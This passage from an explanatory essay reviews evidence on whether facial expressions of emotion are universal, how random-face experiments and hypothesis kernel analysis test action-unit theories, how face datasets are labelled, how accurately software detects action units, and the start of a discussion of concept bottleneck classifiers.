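Vocabulary may explain part of this. The researchers found only 21 clear terms for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, and people with few such words may use "anger" more broadly. The Hadza also often named actions: 58% said the smiling person was smiling or laughing, and 42% said the pouting person was crying. The researchers don't count "crying" as sadness, because naming an action doesn't show that a person inferred an emotion. That is a fair scoring rule, but someone who sees crying may well have seen sadness too, so the 12% for sadness could understate how often the Hadza saw it.

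In a second study, 54 Hadza adults heard a story and chose between two faces, much as the Fore had done. They chose the predicted face about 80% of the time when the other face differed in both pleasantness and activation, but only 64% of the time when the two faces were similar in both, such as a scowl and a gasp. Guessing would give 50%. The Americans scored 90% and 87%. Ekman and Friesen hadn't controlled for pleasantness and activation, so some of the Fore's high scores may reflect pleasantness alone, especially for the happy face. The Hadza still chose the gasp for fear 72% of the time when the other face was similar. People with more schooling chose it more often, but those with no schooling and little Swahili chose it 65% of the time. The Hadza therefore read the gasping face more like the Americans than like the Trobrianders.

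### How much agreement counts?

Defenders of universality stress that people nearly everywhere do better than chance, and Irish cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady as part of the evidence. Elfenbein and Ambady also found an in-group advantage: people judge faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group more accurately. This could have lowered the scores of the Trobrianders and the Hadza, who were judging Western faces, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as 32% against 93%.

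Critics ask for agreement far above chance. Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner suggested that universal recognition should mean agreement of 70% to 90%. In a study by Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins in Burkina Faso, participants matched 47.5% of the faces as predicted, with 84% for happiness but only 33% for anger and 30% for fear. All of these rates are well above the study's chance level of 12.5%, but only the rate for happiness exceeds 70%, so the conclusion depends heavily on which standard is used.

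Gendron and colleagues count eleven studies of small-scale societies since 2008. Four support universality, and three of those had participants choose from a set of options. The other seven found substantial variation, and some of them used the same method, so the task can't fully explain the difference in results. Gendron (2018) reads this newer research as a serious challenge to universality. But translation makes it hard to reach a firm conclusion. Ekman found no Fore word for disgust, and Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues found no single Trobriand word for surprise. Ekman expects cultures to differ most in their emotion words, and finds it remarkable that agreement is as high as it is.

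By 1995 Russell had conceded that the amount of universality was more than 0% and less than 100%. Ekman disliked using a percentage because he thought some aspects of expression were universal and others weren't. There is good evidence that people in very different societies can tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones. The evidence that they agree on specific emotions is much weaker, especially for fear. People in Japan have read fearful faces as surprised, and Trobriand Islanders have read them as threatening.

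This evidence doesn't show what anyone felt. The actors in Tomkins's photographs were posing, and the people who judged them could only be right or wrong about the emotion the researcher had intended. To infer real expressions from shared readings, a researcher has to assume that making these faces and reading them evolved together as one system of signals. If every Hadza adult had called the gasp "fear", that would have been good evidence that Hadza and Americans share an idea of what a frightened face looks like, but a researcher would still have to watch frightened Hadza to find out whether they make that face.

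## How much of an emotion judgement can action units predict?

In most cross-cultural studies, a researcher picked faces that fitted the theory and asked people to label them. Researchers can't discover this way that observers expect an angry face to look different, because the observers see only the faces that were picked. Rachael Jack, Philippe Schyns and colleagues at the University of Glasgow avoided this problem by having a computer choose facial movements at random.

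*Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information* (Chen, Messinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a recent version of an experiment in which observers judge emotions from animated faces. It uses a program that animates action units on realistic faces, which was built from recordings of people who can move each facial muscle separately. On each trial, the program draws a few action units, usually about three, from a set of 41 and gives each one a random strength and timing. An observer watches the animation and chooses one of the six basic emotions, or "other" ("do not know" in some accounts of the work) if none fits. Each observer completes 2,400 trials.

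The researchers then work out which units led to which labels. Suppose one woman labels 2,400 clips, 170 of which include the lip corner puller (AU12). She answers "happy" for 85 of the clips with AU12 (50%) and 223 of the 2,230 clips without it (10%). Because the computer assigned AU12 at random, the other movements are much the same on average in both groups, so the difference very probably comes from AU12 itself.

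This is harder to show with photographs of real smiles, because AU6 often accompanies AU12 in them. Drawing action units at random separates them only partly, because the Glasgow set also includes a few predefined pairs, such as AU6 with AU12.

*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (Gosetti and Jack, 2026) calls the method reverse correlation and describes its results as models of what people expect. The method therefore tests only the link from action units to perceived emotion.

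### What Western and East Asian observers expected

In the first cross-cultural experiment of this kind, 15 Western and 15 East Asian observers labelled 4,800 animations. Only the Westerners associated each of the six emotions with its own set of facial movements. According to HuffPost, both groups interpreted smiles the same way, but the East Asians' answers for surprise, fear, disgust and anger did not form clear categories. Unlike the Westerners, the East Asians relied on early movements around the eyes to judge intensity.

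The University of Glasgow's announcement, *Darwin was wrong* (2012), presented this as a refutation of universal expressions. Fifteen people in each group is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and later results from the same laboratory are more mixed. Gosetti and Jack describe a study of more than 60 emotion words that found four patterns of movement common to both cultures. These patterns mainly conveyed how pleasant and how activated a person seemed, much as Russell would expect. Each culture added its own "accent" to them. For example, both groups expected delight to involve a smile and raised cheeks, but Westerners also expected raised eyebrows and a gaping mouth.

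Chen and colleagues tested 60 Western and 60 East Asian observers and separated the movements that identify an emotion from those that make it look stronger. Western observers mostly used AU6 with AU12 to identify happiness. For East Asian observers, the same pair mainly signalled intensity in five of the six emotions, including sadness and disgust. A program that labels AU6 with AU12 as "happiness" therefore uses a rule that suits Western observers better.

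To find out how much the two cultures shared, Chen and colleagues trained a statistical classifier on one culture's expectations and tested it on the other's. It identified happiness, surprise and sadness accurately across cultures, did less well on disgust and fear, and did not identify anger accurately. Western observers associated anger with a lowered lower lip (AU16), among other movements, and East Asian observers associated it with a raised upper lip (AU10). Surprise had been one of the blurred categories in 2012, so the larger experiment gave a different result for at least one emotion.

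Each group saw only faces of its own ethnicity, so some of these differences may come from the faces rather than the observers. But observers also differ when they judge the same face. In *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face*, the most typical disagreement was that Westerners called a face fearful and East Asians called it surprised. The expectations also have practical uses. Gosetti and Jack report that East Asian users recognised a virtual character's emotions more accurately when the Glasgow group replaced its standard expressions with culturally derived ones.

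### Turning a list into a prediction

Snoek and colleagues tested the seven published sets of configurations compared earlier, using data from 60 Western and 60 East Asian observers who had each labelled 2,400 random faces. They first had to turn each set into a predictive model, because a configuration such as "Anger = 4+5+7+23" doesn't specify what to predict when a face only partly matches it. For example, a face with AU4, AU7 and slightly parted lips has two of the four units and one that isn't on the list.

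Their solution, hypothesis kernel analysis, measures how closely a face resembles each emotion's list.

1. Write the list as a row of numbers, one for each action unit, with 1 for every unit on the list and 0 for the rest.
2. Write the face as a row of the same length, giving each unit's peak strength from 0 (absent) to 1 (maximal).
3. Calculate the similarity of the two rows, using the cosine of the angle between them:

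   similarity = (sum of the face's strengths for the listed units) ÷ (√(sum of all its squared strengths) × √(number of listed units))

4. Convert the six similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called softmax:

   probability = e^similarity ÷ (sum of e^similarity over all six emotions)

Suppose the face has AU4 and AU7 at full strength and AU25 at half strength. The squared strengths add up to 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the square root of that is 1.5. The anger list has four units, two of which are in the face, so the similarity is (1 + 1) ÷ (1.5 × 2), or 0.67. The table gives the results for all six emotions, using the reference configurations. (For simplicity, the calculation counts each unit once, whereas the study treats the left and right sides of some units separately.)

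| Emotion | List | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4+5+7+23 | 0.67 | 24.7% |
| Sadness | 1+4+15 | 0.38 | 18.7% |
| Fear | 1+2+4+5+20+25+26 | 0.38 | 18.5% |
| Disgust | 9+15+16 | 0 | 12.7% |
| Happiness | 6+12 | 0 | 12.7% |
| Surprise | 1+2+5+26 | 0 | 12.7% |

The model predicts anger but still gives happiness a probability of 12.7%, although the face has neither of the action units for happiness. These probabilities are useful for ranking faces from more to less angry, which is all the study's scoring requires, but they shouldn't be read as confidence.

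Similarity also depends on the length of the list. If anger were only 4+7, the same face's similarity to anger would be 0.94, because the face would contain every action unit on the list and few others. Where a theory gives several versions of an emotion, the method uses the one most similar to the face. Snoek and colleagues found in a simulation that Ekman and Friesen's six versions of anger don't give them an unfair advantage.

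### How well the published lists did

The score for each emotion is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For anger, this is the chance that the model gives a higher anger score to a clip that an observer called angry than to a clip that the same observer gave a different emotion label. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always ranking the two clips correctly gives 1.

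Across the seven models and six emotions, the average was 0.68. This means that the models ranked about two pairs in three correctly, when guessing would get one in two, not that they chose the right label 68% of the time. The average was highest for surprise, at 0.76, and lowest for fear, at 0.57, which is not much better than guessing.

The model that Jack and colleagues had derived from observers' labels scored highest overall, at 0.74, while Keltner and colleagues' 2019 list scored 0.66. Jack and colleagues' model had an advantage because the researchers built it from this experiment's own data, although they always tested it on an observer they had left out. Even so, it was only moderately good at predicting that observer's answers.

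The lists predicted Western observers' labels significantly better than East Asian observers' labels for disgust, fear and surprise. For happiness they predicted East Asian observers' labels better, which is odd if East Asians treat AU6 with AU12 mainly as a sign of intensity. Perhaps they see happiness from AU12 alone, and the raised cheeks (AU6) make it look stronger. Snoek and colleagues report no significant difference for anger and sadness.

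### Removing one unit at a time

To find out which units were responsible for these scores, Snoek and colleagues deleted one unit from a list, reran the analysis and compared the results. A lower score meant that the unit had been helping prediction, and a higher score meant that it had been hurting it. This method changes the hypothesis but not the faces, whereas the later experiments remove units inside a trained classifier.

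Removing the nose wrinkler (AU9) worsened predictions of disgust, and removing the upper lid raiser (AU5) worsened predictions of surprise. The international core pattern was the best of the seven at predicting disgust but the worst at predicting fear, because its fear list lacks the brow lowerer (AU4). Adding AU4 greatly improved its predictions of fear.

Removing AU5 improved the prediction of sadness. Only one of the seven models includes AU5 for sadness, and that entry looks like a slip for AU15. If it is, the analysis has caught a copying error, which counts in favour of the method but isn't evidence about sadness.

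The researchers then revised every list separately for each culture, adding all the helpful units and deleting all the harmful ones. They tested the revised lists on 20 new observers per culture, with new faces and new combinations of units. The new data matter because a list adjusted to one set of answers will nearly always fit those answers better. On these data, the typical gain ranged from 0.05 for surprise to 0.12 for anger.

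The differences between cultures were no longer significant either. With only 20 people in each group, a real difference could easily go undetected, but the culture-specific lists also did better for most emotions than revised lists that ignored culture. This suggests that software should use different rules for different groups of observers, at least if the aim is to predict how people will read a face. The revised lists are better predictors, but they make the seven theories harder to tell apart because all seven receive the same additions and deletions.

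Snoek and colleagues repeated the analysis for four states that matter in conversation (bored, confused, interested and thinking), with 20 observers from each culture. Most of the published lists predicted the labels better than chance, and they again did better for Western observers. One list was already so close to the best possible score that revising it made no significant difference.

### The best possible score

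Even a perfect theory of action units could not have scored 1 for the six emotions. Suppose ten people see the same combination of units, and six call it anger while four call it disgust. A model that receives only the units has to give the same answer every time, so it can agree with at most six of the ten. The best score such a model could reach, given these disagreements, is the noise ceiling, which Snoek and colleagues put at 0.88 on average.

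The average of 0.68 therefore leaves two gaps, which call for different remedies.

| Gap | Main source | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.68 to 0.88 | The lists leave out information in the units or use it badly | Better lists, weights for important units, rules for combinations |
| From 0.88 to 1 | People give different labels to the same units | Information about who is looking, or about the face beyond its units |

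The published lists score 0.18 above chance, just under half of the 0.38 between chance and the ceiling. The revised lists close some of the remaining gap, but they still treat every unit as either on or off the list. A model could give AU9 more weight than AU25 for disgust, or interpret AU4 differently when AU1 is also present.

Timing should help as well, since the models used only each unit's peak strength, not when it appeared or how fast it moved. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics and substates underlie emotional signalling in facial movements*, 45 observers judged angry, happy and sad expressions shown only as moving points of light. A model based on the pattern of movement over space and time predicted their choices with more than 60% accuracy. This is a different task with fewer emotions, so the figure can't be compared with an AUROC, but it shows that movement patterns alone carry a good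 deal of information.

A model that gives everyone the same answer cannot close the gap above 0.88, but some of the disagreement between people is predictable. *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions* describes an experiment that mapped the range of faces each person accepts as showing a given emotion. Some people had consistently wide ranges and others narrow ones, and the maps predicted how the same people answered in a separate labelling task. So at least part of what looks like noise in the group data comes from stable differences in how people judge faces.

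Software can learn these habits to some extent. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) generated faces that a neural network found hard to classify, and found that people were unsure about them too. It then adjusted its models to groups and individuals, which improved predictions of people's answers. This may be useful for research on perception, but it would be awkward in a product, which would have to label the same face differently for different viewers.

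The ceiling of 0.88 is only an estimate. It is calculated from repeated observations and would come out as 1 if there were none, according to the documentation for the software package *noiseceiling*. Only 6,473 of the 247,782 trials in the analysis were repeats. Randomly drawn combinations are most likely to repeat when they contain only one or two action units, so the estimate probably depends heavily on very simple faces. Agreement might be higher or lower for expressions with more units.

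The repeats also matched only in their units and peak strengths. Two clips could count as repeats even if the brows dropped quickly on one man and slowly on another. Some of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from real differences between the clips. The ceiling of 0.88 applies to models that use only the units and their strengths, so a model that used timing or the shape of the face might score higher.

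### Recorded faces

Random animations may be a hard test for theories about the faces people actually make. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings of people instead. Nine of the databases contain posed expressions, and five contain spontaneous ones made while watching films or doing tasks chosen to provoke an emotion.

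They ran 3,812 videos through FACET, a commercial program that scores both the six emotions and 20 action units. Then they calculated how much of the variation in the program's emotion scores could be explained by its action unit scores.

| Emotion | Variance explained | Units that contributed most |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% | 12, 25, 6, 14 |
| Disgust | 70% | 9, 10 |
| Anger | 65% | 4, 23, 7 |
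| Surprise | 50% | 26, 2 |
| Sadness | 48% | 1, 15 |
| Fear | 38% | 5, 20 |

Most of these units are the ones that basic emotion theory predicts. However, FACET produced both the action unit scores and the emotion scores from the same videos, so the table doesn't show that action units explain 73% of how people recognise happiness. If FACET scored a shadow as a raised cheek, both its AU6 score and its happiness score could go up, and the error would count as successful prediction. A program that has learned textbook expressions would also tend to give more weight to the textbook units.

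There is some reason to think people would show a similar pattern. In a separate comparison, 124 people judged clips from a sample of 162 and recognised the intended emotion 65% of the time, almost exactly as often as FACET. They also made similar errors, such as mistaking fear for surprise. However, Krumhuber and colleagues did not use these human judgements to calculate the percentages in the table.

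Fear comes last here as it did with the random faces, perhaps because its configuration overlaps so much with the one for surprise.

In the recordings, FACET recognised 70% of the posed expressions and 45% of the spontaneous ones. The posed faces were closer to the textbook configurations, and this closeness explained about 26% of the variation in whether FACET recognised the emotion. Human observers in the smaller comparison also recognised posed expressions better, but rated them less natural.

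### Faces without a setting, and six answers

The choice of faces can raise or lower the results. Calvo, Fernández-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions*, used photographs of posed emotions, animated so that each expression developed from a neutral face. Their 96 students chose the intended emotion 98.5% of the time for happiness and 68.6% for fear. The students had to pick one of six emotions, and the researchers excluded four others who had scored below 50% on three or more of them. The faces in the random-face experiments had no intended emotion, and many of the combinations shown are probably rare in life. Neither kind of study shows how well a list of units would predict the labels people give to faces in everyday life.

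The Glasgow observers could answer "other", but they chose one of the six emotions for about 86% of the clips. They did so even though a computer had assembled the movements at random and they had been told to choose an emotion only if the face matched it. People may see emotion in almost any moving face, but it seems at least as likely that a list of six emotion words encourages them to choose one.

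Snoek and colleagues then left the "other" answers out of their analysis, because none of the theories predicts them. The AUROC scores therefore measure how well a list separates anger from five other emotions when an observer has already decided that the face shows one of the six. If an observer thought a scowling face was concentrating and answered "other", that clip didn't lower the anger list's score, but software in use would have to handle such faces too.

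None of the animations came with a situation either. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) compares people's judgements of a face alone, a situation alone, and the two together. When the face was highly expressive, 82% of the combined judgements were closer to the judgement of the face alone than to that of the situation alone. A list of action units might therefore predict judgements reasonably well without context when someone is grinning or grimacing. Spontaneous expressions tend to be less intense than posed ones, so the situation probably matters most for everyday expressions.

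## How face datasets are labelled and how accurately software detects action units

In the Glasgow experiments, the researchers knew which action units each face contained because their program had put them there. Software that receives a photograph has to find the units itself. It learns to do this from labelled faces, and developers test it using the same kind of labels, so it matters a good deal who assigned the labels.

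### Why emotion labels suited machine learning

Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* describes a 1992 meeting between emotion researchers, including Ekman, and specialists in computer vision and neural networks. Ekman wanted to avoid the hours of work that hand coding required. The report on the meeting sketched a network that takes a 30-by-30-pixel image of a face as 900 brightness values and outputs 0 for "female" or 1 for "male". The method would be the same if the outputs were emotions or action units.

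Campolo thinks the two fields combined so easily because participants in Ekman's labelling experiments already did what a classifier does: look at a photograph of a face and pick from a short list of emotions. Appraisal theory would have been much harder to turn into a classification task, since a photograph rarely shows what the person thinks is blocking their goal. But the engineers who borrowed Ekman's task also took on its weaknesses, including the short list.

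They still lacked labelled faces. The 1992 report complained of a "glaring lack" of a shared database, and researchers have since built many.

### Who labelled the faces

| Dataset | Faces | Posed or spontaneous | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 593 sequences of 123 people, plus 122 smiles made between tasks | Posed, except the smiles | FACS coders for the units; researchers checked the emotions against a FACS table |
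| DISFA | 26 or 27 adults watching videos (accounts differ) | Spontaneous | One FACS coder |
| BP4D | 41 young adults doing eight tasks | Spontaneous | Two FACS coders |
| UNBC-McMaster | People with shoulder pain moving their arms | Spontaneous | FACS coders; a formula turns their codes into a pain score |
| EmotioNet | Photographs from the web | Mixed | Software, for the units |
| AffectNet | About a million photographs from the web | Mixed | Human annotators, for the emotions in part of the collection |
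| FABA | Photographs that overlap with AffectNet | Mixed | The AI model GPT-4V, for the units |
| Aff-Wild2 | Videos recorded outside the laboratory | Mixed | Annotators working partly with software, for the units |

"Spontaneous" here means only that nobody told the participants which face to make. The DISFA and BP4D participants were in a laboratory and knew about the camera.

Even expert labels involve choices that users of the software never see. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal Intervention for Subject-Deconfounded Facial Action Unit Recognition* that the DISFA coder graded each unit from 0 to 5, and that researchers usually count a unit as present only above grade 1. A trace of AU12 therefore counts as absent, and detecting it counts as an error.

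Hand coding is slow, so developers try to do less of it. *Trend-Aware Supervision* (2025) describes a model that estimates intensity after training on about 2% of BP4D's labels and 1% of DISFA's. Other developers use software to do the labelling. Huynh and colleagues used EmotioNet to learn which units occur together and FABA's units to learn which ones go with which emotion, and they acknowledge the model-generated labels as a limitation. A detector's accuracy on such labels measures only its agreement with another program. GPT-4V was also presumably trained on many descriptions of happiness as AU6 with AU12, so it might record both for a smiling face even if the cheeks aren't raised.

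### The circularity in CK+

In the original Cohn-Kanade dataset, the emotion label recorded which expression the experimenter had requested, even if the participant had made a different one. In *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) tried to fix this by comparing the action units in each sequence with the Emotion Prediction Table from the FACS materials, at first accepting only exact matches. They then also allowed extra units that seemed consistent with the emotion. Finally, they watched each sequence to judge whether it looked like the emotion, though they admit that this step wasn't fully independent of the other two.

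Of the 593 sequences, 327 ended up with an emotion label. To keep the label "happy", a face had to contain AU12. Disgust required AU9 or AU10, anger required both AU23 and AU24, and contempt required AU14.

This was a reasonable fix, but it makes CK+ a poor dataset for testing explanations. The network from the earlier example, which relied on visible teeth, could add "AU12 present" to every "happiness" prediction. Whenever the prediction was correct, the unfaithful explanation would still be true of the face, because CK+ kept the "happiness" label only for faces with AU12.

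The guarantee is incomplete. Coders found AU12 in 111 sequences, but only 69 are labelled "happy", so a program can't treat AU12 as equivalent to happiness. Lucey and colleagues also print an angry face coded 4+5+15+17, which includes neither of the units they required for anger. Either the caption is wrong or they made exceptions.

The checked labels leave out distinctions that people see in the unposed smiles in the same dataset. Groups of 10 to 17 people watched 122 smiles that participants had made to the experimenter between tasks, and judged each one as amused, polite, embarrassed, nervous or something else. The judges agreed clearly enough to classify only 54 of the smiles, including 23 as polite and 19 as amused. A rule based on AU12 alone could not separate the polite smiles from the amused ones, because both involve AU12.

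UNBC-McMaster is more directly circular, because its pain score is calculated from the action unit codes. Explaining a high score by naming those units therefore restates the formula. The dataset can be used to test whether a model follows a known rule, but not whether that rule measures pain.

### How a detector works

OpenFace, a free program that many researchers use, is a fairly typical example. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version.

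1. It finds the face in the image and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth fall in about the same place every time.
2. It locates landmarks, which are fixed points along features such as the eyelids and lips.
3. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, its features. The developers started from a network that had learned to recognise whose face it was seeing.
4. A separate layer for each action unit turns the landmarks and features into a shorter list for that unit.
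5. The program compares these lists and adjusts each one in the light of the others that resemble it.
6. It gives each unit a score between 0 and 1, and reports the unit as present if the score passes a threshold.

Step 5 is needed because action units aren't independent. AU6 often accompanies AU12, and Chen and colleagues note that it is difficult to wrinkle the nose (AU9) without also raising the cheeks (AU6). A detector that has learned such relations can use a clear view of the mouth to make a good guess about whether a blurred cheek is raised. This usually improves accuracy but can also produce the false AU6 reports described earlier.

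The threshold in step 6 also affects the explanation a reader sees. If a face scores 0.4 for AU6, the explanation includes raised cheeks at a threshold of 0.3 but omits them at 0.5.

### Why accuracy misleads, and what F1 measures

Most units are absent from most frames. If AU15, the lip corner depressor, appeared in 200 of 10,000 frames, a program that always outputs "absent" would be right for 98% of the frames.

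Now take a detector that finds 120 of the 200 and also reports AU15 in 180 frames that don't contain it. It is right in 9,740 frames, or 97.4%, so by accuracy it is worse than the program that never finds anything. F1, the calculation that also measures agreement between FACS coders, avoids this by ignoring shared absences. For a detector, it combines precision (the share of reported units that are really present) with recall (the share of present units that the detector reports):

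F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's precision is 120 ÷ 300, or 0.40, and its recall is 120 ÷ 200, or 0.60, which gives an F1 of 0.48. The program that always answers "absent" has an F1 of 0.

*Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture* (Saito, Mi and colleagues, 2021) reports two versions of a detector for Aff-Wild2. One had an accuracy of 0.839 and an F1 of 0.460, and the other had a lower accuracy, 0.826, but a higher F1, 0.482. Quoting only the 84% accuracy would hide the low F1 and make the detector look much better than it is.

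Rare units also distort training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Granularity Alignment and State Space Modeling for Robust Multimodal AU Detection*, explain that the many easy "absent" frames can push a network towards predicting "absent" for everything. They gave those frames less weight during training, which raised F1 from 0.578 to 0.595.

F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare because F1 depends on how common the action unit is. If the AU15 detector keeps the same recall and false alarm rate but is tested on a dataset where AU15 appears in 20% of frames instead of 2%, its F1 rises from 0.48 to about 0.72.

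### Current scores

Hu and colleagues compared several free programs on DISFA and BP4D. The figures are averages over the units in each dataset.

| Software | F1 on DISFA | F1 on BP4D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Py-Feat | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| OpenFace 3.0, trained on units alone | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| OpenFace 3.0, trained on several tasks together | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| LibreFace | 0.61 | 0.62 |
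| Best specialised model in the comparison | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The text of the OpenFace 3.0 paper quotes its better action unit scores and its better emotion accuracy from two different versions. The version with the best action unit scores recognised emotions with 56% accuracy. The other reached 60% on emotions but scored only 0.59 for action units on both datasets.

Results are in the same range on Aff-Wild2, the test material for a recurring competition called Affective Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW). Savchenko and Tsypliakova (2026), in *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition*, list scores on its validation videos from 0.39 for the organisers' baseline to 0.58 for the best earlier entry, with 0.547 for their own lightweight system. Yu and colleagues reached 0.595 in the same competition. These scores may be slightly too high, since Savchenko and Tsypliakova chose their thresholds on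 the same videos they used for scoring.

If software detects an action unit with a precision and recall of 0.6, two in five of its detections are false, and it misses two in five real cases. Some of these apparent errors may be the human coder's mistakes, but the software would probably still fail the FACS exam.

None of these three papers reports separate scores for each unit, which someone reading an explanation would need. Older results suggest that accuracy varies widely between units. On the posed faces in CK+, the 2010 system of Lucey and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.998 for a mouth stretched wide open (AU27) and 0.996 for the nose wrinkler (AU9), but 0.892 for the lid tightener (AU7) and 0.803 for the jaw drop (AU26). Modern software is better overall, but AU7 is also hard for human coders and probably remains difficult for software.

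The two studies described earlier mainly tested the emotion labels of the commercial program FACET. For each action unit, FACET gives an evidence score that converts to a probability, where a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 1 means about 91%. Calvo and colleagues found that the unit scores responded as a face changed in small steps from neutral to a full expression. This shows that FACET reacts to movement, but testing whether it identifies the right movement requires comparing its output with human codes. A check of this kind led the researchers in the study of actors to code by hand.

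### Units that come from the emotion

The most troubling ABAW result for anyone who wants explanations is that software can detect action units fairly well from expression scores alone. Savchenko and Tsypliakova took networks trained to recognise eight expressions in AffectNet photographs and trained an action unit detector on their internal features, which reached an F1 of 0.527. A version given only the networks' final output, which is little more than a score for each expression, reached 0.475.

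So a detector can achieve most of its accuracy using only another network's scores for how happy, angry or surprised a face looks. It might report AU6 and AU12 because the face looks happy. If a program then cites AU6 and AU12 to explain "happiness", the explanation is circular, and the reader can't tell.

Developers train detectors on action units and emotions together because this can improve accuracy. OpenFace 3.0, for example, detected action units more accurately when it also learned emotions and gaze direction. A detector that must support explanations may need to give up some of that accuracy, or at least its makers should report how it performs when trained without emotion labels.

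Sound raises a similar problem. Many ABAW entries use a video's sound as well as its images, and a detector given only the sound scored 0.313. Some of that score probably comes from speech, which parts the lips. The score may also mean very little, since a program that always answered "present" would score 0.33 on any unit that appears in a fifth of the frames. Either way, when a system combines sound with images, its "lips parted" result could partly reflect the sound.

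### New people, new datasets and difficult views

BP4D has about 140,000 labelled frames, according to *UAU-Net* (2026), but they come from only 41 people. A network can learn those people's habits along with the action units. Chen and colleagues give the example of a woman who raises her inner brows when she smiles and a man who raises his whole brows and drops his jaw. A network trained on them may predict brow movements in someone who smiles without moving their brows. Their method adds information averaged over all the people in the training data, so that the network's output depends less on whom the new face resembles.

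Saito and colleagues worked on the related problem that people's resting faces differ. Their network compares two frames of the same person and learns which one shows more of an action unit, much as a human coder looks for a neutral frame before scoring. A second network estimates how uncertain each comparison is, for cases when a hand covers the face or the head turns away. Using this second network for every action unit gave a lower F1 than using it for some, so it doesn't seem to help with all of them.

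Explanations are also harder to check when part of the face is covered. Yu and colleagues' system can use information from the rest of the face to analyse a hidden region. If a woman holds a cup in front of her mouth, the software may still report AU12, and it may be right, but a reader cannot confirm this from the photograph.

Hu and colleagues report how head pose affects accuracy for emotion labels, but not for action units. The accuracy of one specialised emotion classifier fell from 62.7% on faces within 15 degrees of the front to 57.4% on faces turned more than 45 degrees. OpenFace 3.0's accuracy fell less, from 60.2% to 58.6%, perhaps because its gaze training data included many turned heads.

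A detector's average score on a dataset doesn't show whether it works equally well for everyone. The people recorded for the original Cohn-Kanade dataset were 18 to 50 years old and 81% were Euro-American, and the people in BP4D were young adults. A detector could mistake permanent wrinkles in an older face for a raised or lowered brow, and it may have more trouble reading shadows on darker skin when most of its training faces are light. Good scores on these datasets would not rule out either error.

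A harder test is to train a detector on one dataset and try it on another. *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) reports training on BP4D and testing on DISFA, using the five units they share. Training on expressions as well as units raised F1 on DISFA by 12.9%, and the full method added another 7.7%. Gains this large suggest that a plain unit detector performs much worse on new faces. Performance dropped more for expression labels than for units, which favours using units as a middle layer, although BP4D and DISFA are also more alike than the two expression datasets are.

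Part of any such drop may come from differences in labelling. If one dataset counts a trace of an action unit as present and the other doesn't, a correct detection can be scored as an error. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) argues for routinely holding out a whole dataset for testing, which would at least give buyers a closer estimate of the accuracy they will get.

### From detector errors to wrong explanations

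An explanation usually includes several action units, and any of them can be wrong. Suppose a program reports three, and each is correct 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are correct in 51% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Units named | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 80% | Each right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 22% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% | 59% |

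This calculation should use precision, because overall accuracy also includes the units that the program correctly left out.

A detector's errors on different action units are rarely independent. If it infers AU6 from AU12, it will tend to get both right or both wrong. If it is 80% accurate on each of three units, it can get all three right on as many as 80% of faces, if the errors always fall on the same faces, or as few as 40%, if no two errors fall on the same face. Overlapping errors make more explanations fully correct, but they also mean that the three units aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

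The table doesn't count units that the detector misses, and these can do more harm. Under the CK+ criteria, a fearful face normally needs AU1, AU2 and AU4, while AU1 and AU2 are enough for surprise. If the software misses AU4 in a frightened face, it may output "surprise, because the inner and outer brows are raised". Both movements are visible in the photograph, so checking the stated reason won't reveal the error.

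## Classifiers that reach an emotion label through action units

A concept bottleneck model predicts the emotion label from action unit scores alone, so a user can correct a score that looks wrong and see whether the label changes.

### Why choose action units?

Developers who use action units don't have to invent their own vocabulary, because FACS already lists 44 units with written criteria. Trained coders have labelled these units in several datasets. Most units show in a small part of the face, so a reader who sees "AU12" knows to look at the lip corners. *CLIP-AUTT* (2026) presents a system that adapts to how individual people express pain and stress. It uses 46 units and describes them as anatomically grounded and interpretable.

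Some clinicians know the vocabulary too. According to *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, human observers usually assess facial expressions of pain with either observation scales or FACS. A nurse who has used one of these would probably find "lowered brows, tightened eyelids" more informative than a number alone.

The best reason to use action units as an intermediate step may be that people can check them before anyone infers an emotion. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) uses them to look for bias in "happiness" labels. It first compares OpenFace's output with hand-coded units for 24,600 EmotioNet photographs, and concludes that OpenFace detects AU6 and AU12 imperfectly but without bias between men and women. It then uses the two units as a benchmark for the labels. If annotators call women happy more often than men whose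 faces show the same AU6 and AU12, something other than those movements is influencing them. Without a separate description of the face, it would be hard to tell whether the annotators were biased or men and women really smiled different amounts.

However, the noise ceiling in the random-face experiments suggests that action units sometimes don't contain enough information to choose an emotion.

### The concept bottleneck

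Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the design with two functions:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

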